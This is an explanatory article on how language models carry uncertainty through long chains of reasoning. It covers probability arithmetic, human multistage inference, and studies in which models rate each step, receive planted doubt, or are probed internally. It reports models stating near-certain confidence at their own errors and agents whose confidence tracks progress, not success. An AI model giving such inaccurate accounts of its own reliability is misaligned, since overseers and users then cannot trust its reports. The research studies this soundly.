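# How language models track the support for intermediate conclusions in long reasoning

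## Support, confidence and how doubt should add up along a chain of reasoning

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it. It usually does better on hard questions if it first works towards the answer in writing, and this intermediate text is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a good answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

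As a model reasons, it reaches intermediate conclusions, which later steps use as premises. Some rest on solid evidence and others are little better than guesses, but the form of a later step doesn't show which kind it uses. So it matters whether the model still considers how well supported an earlier conclusion was when it builds on it.

Suppose a household asks a model why its electricity bill has gone up by $60 a month. The model writes that the rise began in November, the same month the household bought an electric heater, so the heater is probably responsible. It then calculates that running the heater half as long would save $30 a month, so a $90 timer would pay for itself in three months, and it recommends the timer. The word "probably" appears only in the first step. But nobody has measured how much electricity the heater uses. The supplier might have raised its prices in November,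 or an old refrigerator might be failing.

### Truth, support, confidence and origin

The truth, support, confidence and origin of the claim "the heater caused the rise" are easy to confuse. Its truth depends on the heater and the meter, not on anything the model writes. Its support is how strongly the available evidence and the earlier steps back it. Here the support is thin, because the model has only two events in the same month to go on. Confidence is the probability that the model states for the claim, or that researchers read from its outputs or internal activity. On the same thin evidence, one model might state 60% and another 95%. The claim's origin is its source, which here is the model's own inference. If the household had written "we put a meter on the heater and it accounts for the whole rise", the claim would have come from the user and would deserve far more trust.

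A claim's support, its truth and the model's confidence in it do not always match. A well-supported claim can be false, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model was careless with its evidence. A wild guess can also be right, and high confidence may or may not reflect good support. A claim's origin matters because it determines what a check can establish. Rereading the conversation will settle whether the household said something about the heater, but it will not show how much the heater consumed.

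If the heater did not cause the rise, the $30 saving is wrong, even though half of 60 is 30. This is an inherited error, a false result reached by a valid step from a faulty earlier conclusion. Researchers also call it accumulation or propagated error. It differs from a fresh mistake, such as halving 60 and getting 40. Someone who checks only the division will miss the inherited error, while marking every false statement gives three errors in the household's answer (the cause, the saving and the payback time), even though the model made only one mistake.

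### Multiplying doubt along the chain

Step confidence is confidence that one step is right, and chain confidence is confidence that every step so far is right. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open-weight models state both figures after each step of a mathematics problem, and their chain confidence hardly changed when they made their first error. Chain confidence should fall as steps are added even without an error, because the probability that five steps are all right can't be higher than the probability that the first four are, given the same evidence. Only new evidence, such as a later calculation that confirms an early one, can justify raising it.

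How fast it should fall depends on what the step figures mean. Suppose each figure is conditional, so that 0.95 for step four means "if steps one to three are right, this one is right with probability 0.95". Then chain confidence is simply the product:

P(all five right) = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If each step has a 0.95 probability of being correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the probability that the whole chain is correct is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.36 after twenty. Multiplying these conditional probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

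The figures might instead be unconditional, so that 0.95 for step four is the probability that step four is right, without assuming that the earlier steps are. Five figures of 0.95 then only confine the probability that the whole chain is right to between 0.75 and 0.95. It is 0.75 if no two steps ever fail together, because the five 5% chances of failure add up to 25%. It is 0.95 if the steps all fail together or not at all, because the chain then fails 5% of the time. In general, the upper bound is the lowest step confidence, and the lower bound is one minus the sum of the failure chances, or zero if that sum exceeds one. With twenty steps at 0.95, the lower bound is zero.

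Where a real chain falls in that range depends on how its errors arise. Separate arithmetic errors in different steps move it towards the lower end, while inherited errors move it towards the upper end because one early mistake spoils several steps at once. A request for "step confidence" doesn't specify which kind of figure the model should give, which matters when someone multiplies these figures together.

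### What a weak premise does to a conclusion

Chain confidence is often not what a person wants to know. The household cares whether its bill will fall. Call the claim about the heater A, and let C be the conclusion that the bill will be lower next quarter if they buy the timer. Say A has a probability of 0.6. If A is true, C has a probability of 0.9. If A is false, C still has a probability of 0.3, since milder weather may bring the bill down anyway. C can come true by two routes, and the right figure adds them:

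P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not-A) × P(C given not-A)

P(C) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

A reasoner who treats A as settled drops the second route and rounds 0.6 up to 1, which gives C a probability of 0.9. This is too high by 0.24, which is the doubt about A (0.4) times the difference A makes to C (0.9 minus 0.3). The reasoner may judge correctly how likely C is given A and still be badly wrong about C.

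The opposite mistake is to multiply 0.6 by 0.9 and treat the result, 0.54, as the probability of C. That number is the chain confidence, the probability that A and C are both true. It is too low for C because it leaves out the mild winter. A conclusion is always at least as probable as the chain that led to it. This gap also appears in practice. Theron examined 2,017 solutions with a reasoning error, and 231 of them still reached the correct answer.

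The formula also shows when a weak premise is harmless. It can be rearranged as P(C) = 0.3 + 0.6 × P(A), so if further evidence lowered P(A) from 0.6 to 0.2, P(C) would drop from 0.66 to 0.42. Now suppose the supplier has announced a large price cut. The bill will probably fall whatever the heater did, so P(C given not-A) rises to 0.85 and P(C) rises to 0.88. Lowering P(A) to 0.2 now reduces P(C) only to 0.86, because the price cut supports C whether or not A is true. So a reasoner who finds that an early claim was shaky should not automatically throw out every later claim, but should check how much each one depends on the shaky one, as measured by the difference between the two conditional probabilities.

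Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper from the US Army's behavioural research institute, give the rule of thumb that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This is correct for chain confidence and for a conclusion supported only by the chain. It fails in the household example, where confidence is 0.66 in the conclusion but only 0.6 in the premise.

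Their paper makes a better-supported claim about longer chains, which is that intermediate stages weaken the effect of the original evidence on the final conclusion. If a further claim D depends on C alone, with the same conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, D deserves about 0.70. Learning for certain whether A was true would move C to either 0.9 or 0.3, but it would move D only to 0.84 or 0.48. A reasoner who treats every conclusion as settled on reaching it misses this and gives 0.9 at each link, however many there are.

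### Measuring whether confidence is any good

All of this arithmetic needs figures that behave like probabilities, and researchers test that in several ways.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its claims are true. About 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 should be true. Good calibration does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since a model that solves 70% of problems and gives every answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated.

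The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. If the household's conclusion has a 0.66 chance of being true, stating 0.66 scores 0.224 on average, while stating 0.9 scores 0.282, which is worse than answering 0.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 0.97 to every correct step and 0.96 to every incorrect one would have a perfect AUROC, but its scores would be useless for multiplying to get the confidence in a whole chain.

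*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to quantify a language model's uncertainty, treats ranking and calibration as separate aims. For most methods that compare several answers from the same model, it lists only ranking tests. A ranking is enough to decide which step to recheck first, but not to work out that a conclusion deserves a confidence of 0.66.

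### The same mistake in people

Psychologists studied this problem decades ago as multistage inference, where the result of one uncertain inference becomes the input to the next. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is named after one suspected shortcut. *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) describes two. A person who follows the "as if" strategy treats a doubtful report as though its source were perfectly reliable, which is the reasoning that turned 0.66 into 0.9. A person who follows the "best guess" strategy is a little more careful. They concentrate on the most likely state of affairs, tend to ignore what would follow from the others, and then adjust the estimate to reflect the doubt.

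The Army was interested because of intelligence work. In one experiment that Johnson and Halpin report, 18 enlisted men worked through 24 problems in which they had to identify an enemy division as air, armor or mechanized. The evidence was sometimes about the division itself and sometimes only about a battalion or company, in which case the men had to reason up to the division through one or two further stages. They were given the probabilities for each stage. The more stages there were between the evidence and the division, the more extreme their estimates were compared with what probability theory allowed.

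People do take some account of doubt. When Johnson gave 22 soldiers reports from sources of varying reliability, their odds were mostly too cautious. But their odds fell too slowly as the sources got less reliable, and at the lowest reliability most of the soldiers were overconfident. Johnson and Halpin compared the soldiers' odds with the predictions of several rules. The correct rule accounted for about 10% of the variance, while two rules that use reliability as a multiplying discount accounted for 44% and 67%. So the soldiers discounted unreliable reports, but by a rule that is least accurate when the source is poor and the report would be strong evidence if true.

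Nearly thirty years later, professional analysts made a similar mistake in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the U.S. intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraqi weapons programs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that, in a few significant instances, the analysis suffered from "layering", in which analysts built assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty of those judgments. The committee's members backed the finding unanimously, according to a press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

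Its chemical weapons example has the same structure as the household's timer. According to the estimate, Iraq had renewed production of chemical agents and stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons. Those assessments rested largely on another, that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between sites in the spring of 2002. That one rested largely on a third, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible indicator of chemical or biological weapons activity. The estimate described a program that was advancing and growing, and its readers could not tell how little direct reporting supported that description.

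The committee called building on earlier judgments legitimate and often useful, so long as the new assessment conveys the accumulated doubt. Haste may have contributed to the overconfidence, since the drafters had under three weeks and began from language in existing papers. The committee also blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, which led analysts to discount contrary evidence. Because these causes worked together, we cannot tell from this case how much of the overconfidence came from layering alone.

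Controlled experiments can distinguish people who carry uncertainty through to the next step from people who ignore it. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) begins with a furry animal seen at a distance, which is a rabbit with probability 0.7 and a skunk with probability 0.3. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the probability that this animal hops is 0.566. Someone who treats it as definitely a rabbit would answer 0.8.

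The researchers told online participants about a lake that had lost two species. One kind of snail could explain both losses, or two other kinds could explain them together. Most participants preferred the single cause. They then estimated how likely it was that the lake also had a growth of bacteria, which each explanation produced either "occasionally" or "usually". Anyone who takes both explanations into account should give a higher estimate when the less likely one produces bacteria "usually" rather than "occasionally". The table gives the average estimates, in percent, of the participants who rated the favored explanation at least as likely as its rival.

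| Experiment | Bacteria occasional under both explanations | Usual only under the likelier one | Usual only under the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants choose an explanation | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 2: participants rate both explanations | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| 3A: participants read the odds of each cause | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| 3B: as 3A, with all other probabilities as numbers | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

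In the first three experiments, participants ignored the less likely explanation. Changing what it implied never raised their estimates. The second experiment shows this most clearly, because participants had just stated their own doubt. They gave the favored explanation 66% on average and its rival 34%, then on the next page reasoned as if the 34% were zero. So a person can report uncertainty accurately when asked and still leave it out of the next inference. Confidence figures alone, whether from a person or a model, therefore cannot show that the doubt behind them affects later steps.

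Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) later found the same pattern in eight studies, reported in *Belief digitization*. They suggest that people take the shortcut because they struggle to simulate outcomes in hypothetical worlds. *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, by Johnson and Hill, extended the research to forecasts of asset prices.

Experiment 3B is the exception. Its participants were told that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%, so they had all the numbers for the formula. Their estimates were about 14 points higher when the less likely cause usually, rather than occasionally, produced bacteria. With odds of 65 to 35, the correct difference is 21 points. Johnson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who see all the figures may treat the question as mathematics and stop relying on their ordinary way of holding beliefs.

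## An experiment in which models rate each step and the whole chain

In Johnson, Merchant and Keil's second experiment, people reported their doubt accurately but did not use it in their next inference. Theron tested language models on both reporting doubt and using it, by having them rate their confidence after every step and then changing the ratings to see whether later steps would respond. The result was nearly the reverse of the human one. The models' ratings barely reflected their mistakes, but the models did react when Theron replaced a rating with a low one.

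### How the experiment worked

The four models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which have between 7 and 14.7 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). None is a reasoning model. They worked on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH-500. Theron used only the MATH-500 problems from the middle difficulty levels in four subjects. Each model tried each problem eight times, for a total of 15,200 attempts.

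After every step, the model had to write its step confidence, for the step "taken on its own", and its chain confidence, labelled "on-track", both as percentages.

Theron wanted mistakes on problems that the model was able to solve, since a mistake on a problem it can't solve is weak evidence about self-monitoring. After discarding attempts in the wrong format, Theron kept only the problems that a model got right between 15% and 85% of the time, with at least four usable attempts each. That left 3,873 attempts. Phi-4 solved most problems too often for them to qualify. Its figures are the least certain because they rest on only 25 problems, compared with 177 to 184 for each of the other models.

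Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model from Anthropic, then looked for the first wrong step in each attempt, with instructions to ignore errors inherited from earlier steps. It had a correct solution for comparison and could not see the ratings.

Theron tested this judge on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the first error. The judge picked the exact step in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It found no error in 97 of the 100 sound ones. Theron also marked 30 of the experiment's attempts by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on the exact step in 28. Errors of one step hardly affect the averages, because the models' chain confidence was almost the same one step before and one step after the marked error.

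### Confidence at the first error

The table compares chain confidence at the first error with chain confidence at matching steps, which are at the same position in sound solutions to the same problems. It also shows the share of steps at which chain confidence dropped by 10 points or more.

| Model | Chain confidence at first error | Average in sound solutions | Drops of 10+ points at first error | Drops of 10+ points at matching sound steps |
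|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Mistral made an error in 761 of the 1,197 attempts that remained in the analysis. The choice of problems guaranteed a high failure rate, but the model's ratings did not reflect it. Llama's ratings reflected its errors a little better. They dropped about twice as often at a first error as at a matching sound step, but more than 90% of its errors produced no drop.

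Theron also calculated how well the ratings separated on-track steps from off-track ones across whole solutions. He counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, because the chain has failed from that point. On this measure, chain confidence had an AUROC of 0.600 for Llama and between 0.502 and 0.526 for the other models.

Even Llama's AUROC of 0.600 overstates how well it detects errors, because off-track steps come late in a solution and on-track steps come early. On the same data, the step number alone has an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. A model that lowered its chain confidence by one point at every step, whatever it had just written, would get the same AUROC as the step number without detecting any errors.

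Theron removed this effect by comparing each step only with steps at the same position in other solutions. Llama's AUROC fell to 0.561. Qwen's rose from 0.508 to 0.537, probably because its ratings rose gradually during a solution, which had lowered its original AUROC. Mistral scored 0.525 and Phi-4 exactly 0.500.

Step confidence did no better, at 0.500 to 0.552, but this is a less fair test of it because a step that correctly halves a wrong number deserves high step confidence, yet counts as off track. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by discarding every wrong step after the first. It reports that on questions that require combining several facts, a standard method that asks a model whether a statement is true picked out the first wrong step with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4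 and a DeepSeek model.

Position and length can mislead in other studies too. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had a larger Qwen model answer 300 questions by searching for information step by step. It succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps and in 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. On such data, any score that grows with length will seem to detect failure. At each step the model also stated the probability that its final answer would be right. These probabilities had an AUROC of 0.591, against 0.562 for a formula that used only the step number. Their Brier score of 0.251 was worse than the formula's 0.228 and no better than always answering 0.5. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) takes the same precaution with a small reasoning model, since shorter chains are more often correct.

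### Ratings that do not add up

In Theron's data, the models' confidence in the whole chain stayed close to their confidence in each step instead of falling well below it. At the first error, the two ratings differed by an average of 0.47 points for Llama and less for the other models.

If the step ratings are conditional, the stated chain confidence was too high by 9.2 points in Qwen, 1.7 in Llama, 0.7 in Phi-4 and 0.6 in Mistral. A model that rates every step near 100% will have a small gap even if it only repeats its last rating for the whole chain, so the small gaps in Llama, Phi-4 and Mistral don't show that they combined their step ratings almost correctly. Three steps at 95% multiply to 86%, so repeating 95% is 9 points too high, while three steps at 99.9% multiply to 99.7%, so repeating 99.9% is only 0.2 points too high.

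Qwen's 95% is partly defensible because the prompt asks for a rating of each step "taken on its own", which might mean an unconditional rating. On that reading, 95% is barely possible, and only if the steps almost always failed together or not at all.

Software can do the multiplication instead of the model. When Lin and colleagues tried this on their 300 searches, the product estimated success somewhat better than the model's stated probability did. The average gap between estimate and success rate was 8.4 points for the product and 12.5 points for the stated probability, and the AUROCs were 0.630 and 0.591. But the product started far above the real success rate and ended below it. It also falls at nearly every step regardless of what happens, so part of its advantage may again come from tracking the step's position in the search.

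Theron had also expected a "confidence ratchet", in which a rating that dropped at an error might recover faster than one that dropped in a sound solution, hiding the error from anyone reading later ratings. The data contained 117 drops of 10 points or more that were followed by another step, 53 at first errors and 64 in sound solutions. Theron measured how much of each drop the model regained at the next step and found no faster recovery after errors. The best estimate was that recovery was slower by 7% of the drop, but the data are compatible with anything from 26% slower to 12% faster. This result is mainly about Llama, which supplied 88 of the 117 drops, because the other models showed too little doubt to test the idea.

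### Planting doubt

For the second part of the study, Theron cut off faulty attempts just after the text of the first wrong step and set both ratings by hand to 95%, 50% or 10%. The model then continued each version eight times. Theron did the same with sound attempts, cut at similar positions, using only 95% and 10%. Because the 95% and 10% versions have the same format, any difference between them comes from the number.

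| Model | Right answers after a faulty step, rated 95% | Faulty step, rated 10% | Right answers after a sound step, rated 95% | Sound step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A planted 10% rating raised the correction rate in every model, by between 3.7 points (Mistral) and 22.5 points (Phi-4). It also made every model discard good work.

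Both effects mostly grew when the prompt included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever chain confidence was below 50%. With this instruction, after a faulty step rated 10%, Qwen reached the right answer 38.0% of the time, Llama 32.5%, Phi-4 38.5% and Mistral only 9.4%. After a sound step, though, the low rating reduced Llama's accuracy by 22.8 points.

Theron counted how often the continuations contained words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate". With the instruction and a 10% rating, Llama used them in 92.3% of its continuations from faulty steps and 91.7% of those from sound steps. Phi-4 used them in 83.5% of each. So whether these models rechecked their reasoning depended on the rating they were shown and hardly at all on whether the step was faulty.

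Reconsidering often failed to help. Llama reconsidered nine times out of ten but got fewer than a third of the answers right. In another version, Theron left the model's own ratings in place and added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. Without the instruction to re-examine, Phi-4 then reached the right answer in only 43.0% of its continuations and Mistral in only 13.3%.

So a written expression of doubt can affect the steps after it, but in most of the models the degree of doubt made little difference. In Qwen, Mistral and Phi-4, a rating of 50% produced nearly as much correction as one of 10%, and only Llama clearly distinguished the two. The experiment also does not test whether the models adjusted each later conclusion according to how much it relied on the doubtful step, since it scores only whether the final answer is right.

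### How accurate an outside monitor has to be

If models respond to doubt but do not express it at the right moment, a separate program could check each step and insert a low rating wherever an error seemed likely. The program would sometimes be wrong, and the table above can be used to calculate how often it could be wrong and still be useful.

Let p be the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that fall on steps that really are faulty. Let G be the gain in right answers from planting doubt on a faulty step, and L the loss from planting it on a sound one. Then the average effect of a flag is:

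effect = p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L). For Llama, G is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and L is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. A monitor whose flags were correct 50% of the time would make Llama worse by 1.4 points per flag, and one whose flags were correct 70% of the time would make it better by 3.2 points per flag.

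The same calculation gives 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. With the instruction to re-examine, the thresholds become 28% for Qwen, 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral. Phi-4's threshold falls to 20.5%, but this figure is based on only 18 sound starting points and a loss that could be due to chance.

These thresholds are probably too low for Llama. They compare a planted 10% with a planted 95%, but without a flag the model would keep its own rating. Llama recovered from 13.4% of faulty steps with its own ratings, compared with 10.6% with the planted 95%, so a flag adds only 7.4 points. Theron did not run the sound steps with the models' own ratings. If the loss there is still 13.0 points, the break-even precision rises to 64%.

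Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If one step in ten is faulty, it makes 80 correct flags and 45 false ones in 1,000 steps, a precision of 64%. If one step in twenty is faulty, it makes 40 correct flags and about 48 false ones, a precision of 46%. The same monitor might therefore help Llama on hard problems, where more steps are faulty, but harm it on easier ones.

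By this standard, Llama's own ratings would make a very poor monitor. They dropped by 10 points at 8.7% of first errors and at 4.1% of matching sound steps. If one step in ten were faulty, only about 19% of the drops would occur at faulty steps.

False alarms also add up over a long solution. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and a first error at step six, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm before the error. Theron treats this as a loss of about 23 points, which assumes that every false alarm ruins the attempt. If each false alarm instead lowered the score by 13 points, as measured for Llama, the loss would be nearer 3 points.

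### Whether the results carry over to reasoning models

Theron offers three possible explanations for why the models fail to notice errors. A model that has just written a step may tend to continue as if the step were correct. It may be unable to judge the step at all. Or it may detect the error internally, but its rating doesn't reflect this because it has to write a percentage in a fixed format after every line. Phi-4 is much better at mathematics than the other models, but its ratings were no better, which is weak evidence against the second explanation.

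The evidence for the problem with the format is stronger. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier using a small Qwen model's internal activity identified wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. Theron suggests checking for this problem by showing each model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt and asking whether the last step is right, but did not do so. The near-chance results in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures* make it doubtful that asking separately would be enough.

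The experiment's largest gap is that all four models are small and had no training in long reasoning. Reasoning models are better at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) examines a "blind spot", the tendency of models to miss errors in their own text that they would correct in somebody else's. This blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models. On these tests Phi-4 scored 0.325, its reasoning version scored 0.707, and Phi-4 with the word "Wait" added scored 0.701. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from whether a model starts checking, which fits the effect of Theron's planted ratings.

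But reasoning models do not recover fully either. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), researchers inserted a wrong or misleading line of thought into a model's reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" usually helped, but performance reached at most about half its normal level.

No published test appears to do for reasoning models what Theron did for these four, which was to score their stated confidence in each step and in the whole chain against the first wrong step. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came close in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. One of their prompts asked reasoning models for their confidence at each step, but they scored only the confidence in the final answer. The models often stated more than 85% confidence when they were wrong, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. An earlier version of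 the paper (2025) left the calibration of intermediate steps to future benchmarks.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They stopped models at eleven points between the start and end of their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence figure each time. Calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on in reasoning models, but not in comparable models without reasoning training. When the researchers removed the detours and changes of mind from one reasoning model's chains, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 4 points to 16. This suggests that reconsidering affects later confidence. However, the questions were factual and needed little reasoning, so few answers depended on a long series of earlier conclusions.

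Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, did work step by step, but they compared each step's wording with estimates of the model's internal confidence and did not look for first errors. They found that training Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning made it sound much less sure. Its score for decisive wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 on a set of graduate-level questions, while two estimates of its internal confidence rose slightly. At least in this case, a reasoning model's hedges are therefore no more reliable as a sign of doubt than Theron's percentages.

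In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), larger models (GPT and Claude) also estimated their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through long tasks. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of cases, as it should if doubt compounds, but it fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Its confidence tracked how far the run had gone, much like the imaginary model that subtracts a point at every step.

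In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on web research and difficult exam questions. Halfway through, the models' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. The AUROC for predicting failure was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and reached 0.85 at the end. A low halfway AUROC does not always mean poor judgment, because the agents often switched to another line of search, and a low rating may have been right for the line they abandoned. On command-line tasks, where early actions change files and so affect later steps, the halfway AUROC for three of the models was between 0.66 and 0.78. These AUROCs measure how well confidence predicted the outcome of the whole task, so they cannot show whether confidence fell at the step that went wrong.

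## Experiments that look for uncertainty inside the model

Theron could not rule out that the four models detected their errors internally but didn't report them. To test this, researchers need a measure other than stated confidence. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden activations or hidden states, and turns them into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can record the activations, read the probabilities, or restart the model partway through its reasoning and see what conclusion it reaches.

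### Resampling a chain of thought

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined restarts with recorded activations. For the restarts they used Forking Paths Analysis, a method from Bigelow and colleagues that begins with one chain of thought, the base path. At each token position t, the researchers keep the text before t, insert each of the likeliest tokens in turn, and let the model finish the solution several times. They then average the final answers, weighted by the probabilities of the text that led to them. This gives the outcome distribution at t:

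o_t = E[R(text before t, token w, continuation s)]

R is the final answer a continuation reaches, and E is the average over tokens and continuations. Suppose the model would write "profit" next with probability 0.7 and "loss" with probability 0.3, and that answer B follows in 80% of the continuations after "profit" and 10% of those after "loss". The outcome distribution then gives B a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

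In one of their examples, Llama-3.2 3B, a small model without reasoning training, was told that selling a book for 27.50 makes a 10% profit and was asked for the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. It correctly calculated that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the right answer a 3% profit. But then it wrote that it would "calculate the loss", and at the word "loss" the outcome distribution shifted from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. The word introduced the intermediate conclusion that the book sold at a loss, even though the model had already calculated a cost below the selling price.

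The researchers then tried to steer the model towards the right answer by changing its activations. They took 500 solutions that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in another, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. They added this difference to the activations at a chosen token and at every token the model wrote afterwards. They measured steering success as the share of ten continuations that reached the right answer, minus the share expected without steering.

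Steering succeeded fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the whole solution, the correlation between the success rate and the unsteered probability of the right answer, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.57. The average over four examples was 0.64. These correlations show that steering towards an answer works better where that answer is already more likely. Zur and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that a model is easiest to steer while it is undecided. They chose questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten attempts, so the result may not hold where the model is usually consistent.

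In a second experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the outcome distribution at a token from the model's activations there. The probe's KL loss, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match, was 0.11. Predicting equal probabilities for all answers gave a loss of 1.53, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85.

Much of this success came from the text itself. A probe trained on a different model's activations for the same text, those of Gemma-2 2B, had a loss of 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the probe on Llama's activations. Only this difference suggests that Llama's activations held information about its future answers that another model could not extract from the text. That inference is based on ten questions and assumes that the two models represent the text equally well.

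The samples are small because analysing a single solution this way takes millions of tokens. *Forking Fast* (2026) pools results from neighbouring positions, which locates the forks just as accurately with about a quarter of the tokens.

An earlier attempt to measure belief updating during a chain of thought failed. It used five Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and simple multiple-choice arithmetic. As expected, when a model had got a question wrong, resampling the rest of its solution from an early sentence often produced the right answer, while resampling from a late sentence seldom did. But linear probes could hardly predict the final answer until the model had calculated it, at which point they could read it off. A variant of the probe gave promising results because it had learned that the models favoured certain answer letters at certain points in a solution.

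Model size, the lack of reasoning training and the type of probe may all have contributed. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes again performed near chance, but probes that combined activations from all the text so far could predict the model's final answer. On easy questions, they could do this long before another model could infer the answer from the text. Almost all backtracking occurred in solutions where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, but the two did not reliably happen at the same point.

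### The shape of uncertainty over a solution

A cheaper approach uses the numbers that a model produces as it writes, without any restarts. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, calculated three measures at every token:

- Distributional uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible token v.
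- Committal uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the model chose.
- Epistemic uncertainty should show how well the training data prepared the model for this token. Its estimate is the squared length of the gradient of p, which measures how much p would change if the model's parameters changed slightly.

If the chosen token's probability p is 0.5, committal uncertainty is 0.25 whatever the alternatives are. Distributional uncertainty is 1 bit if there is one alternative at 0.5, but 2.66 bits if there are ten at 0.05 each. If a model had only two parameters, and p changed at a rate of 0.3 with one and 0.4 with the other, the epistemic measure would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

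The researchers calculated each measure for the next token and again for the eventual final answer, which gave six series per solution. They summarized each series with five features: its averages early, midway and late in the solution, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and r², which measures how closely the series follows that line. A series of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 has an r² of 1, while 0.8, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 has an r² of about 0.74, because most of the fall comes in the first step. A classifier then used the 30 features, together called the "uncertainty trace profile", to predict whether the final answer was right.

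| Model | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

These figures are for logistic regression, the simpler of two classifiers. The best AUROC, 0.807, was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the same model's profile was hardly better than guessing. With only the first 300 tokens, the AUROC on GSM8K was still 0.801, although 300 tokens can be most of a short solution.

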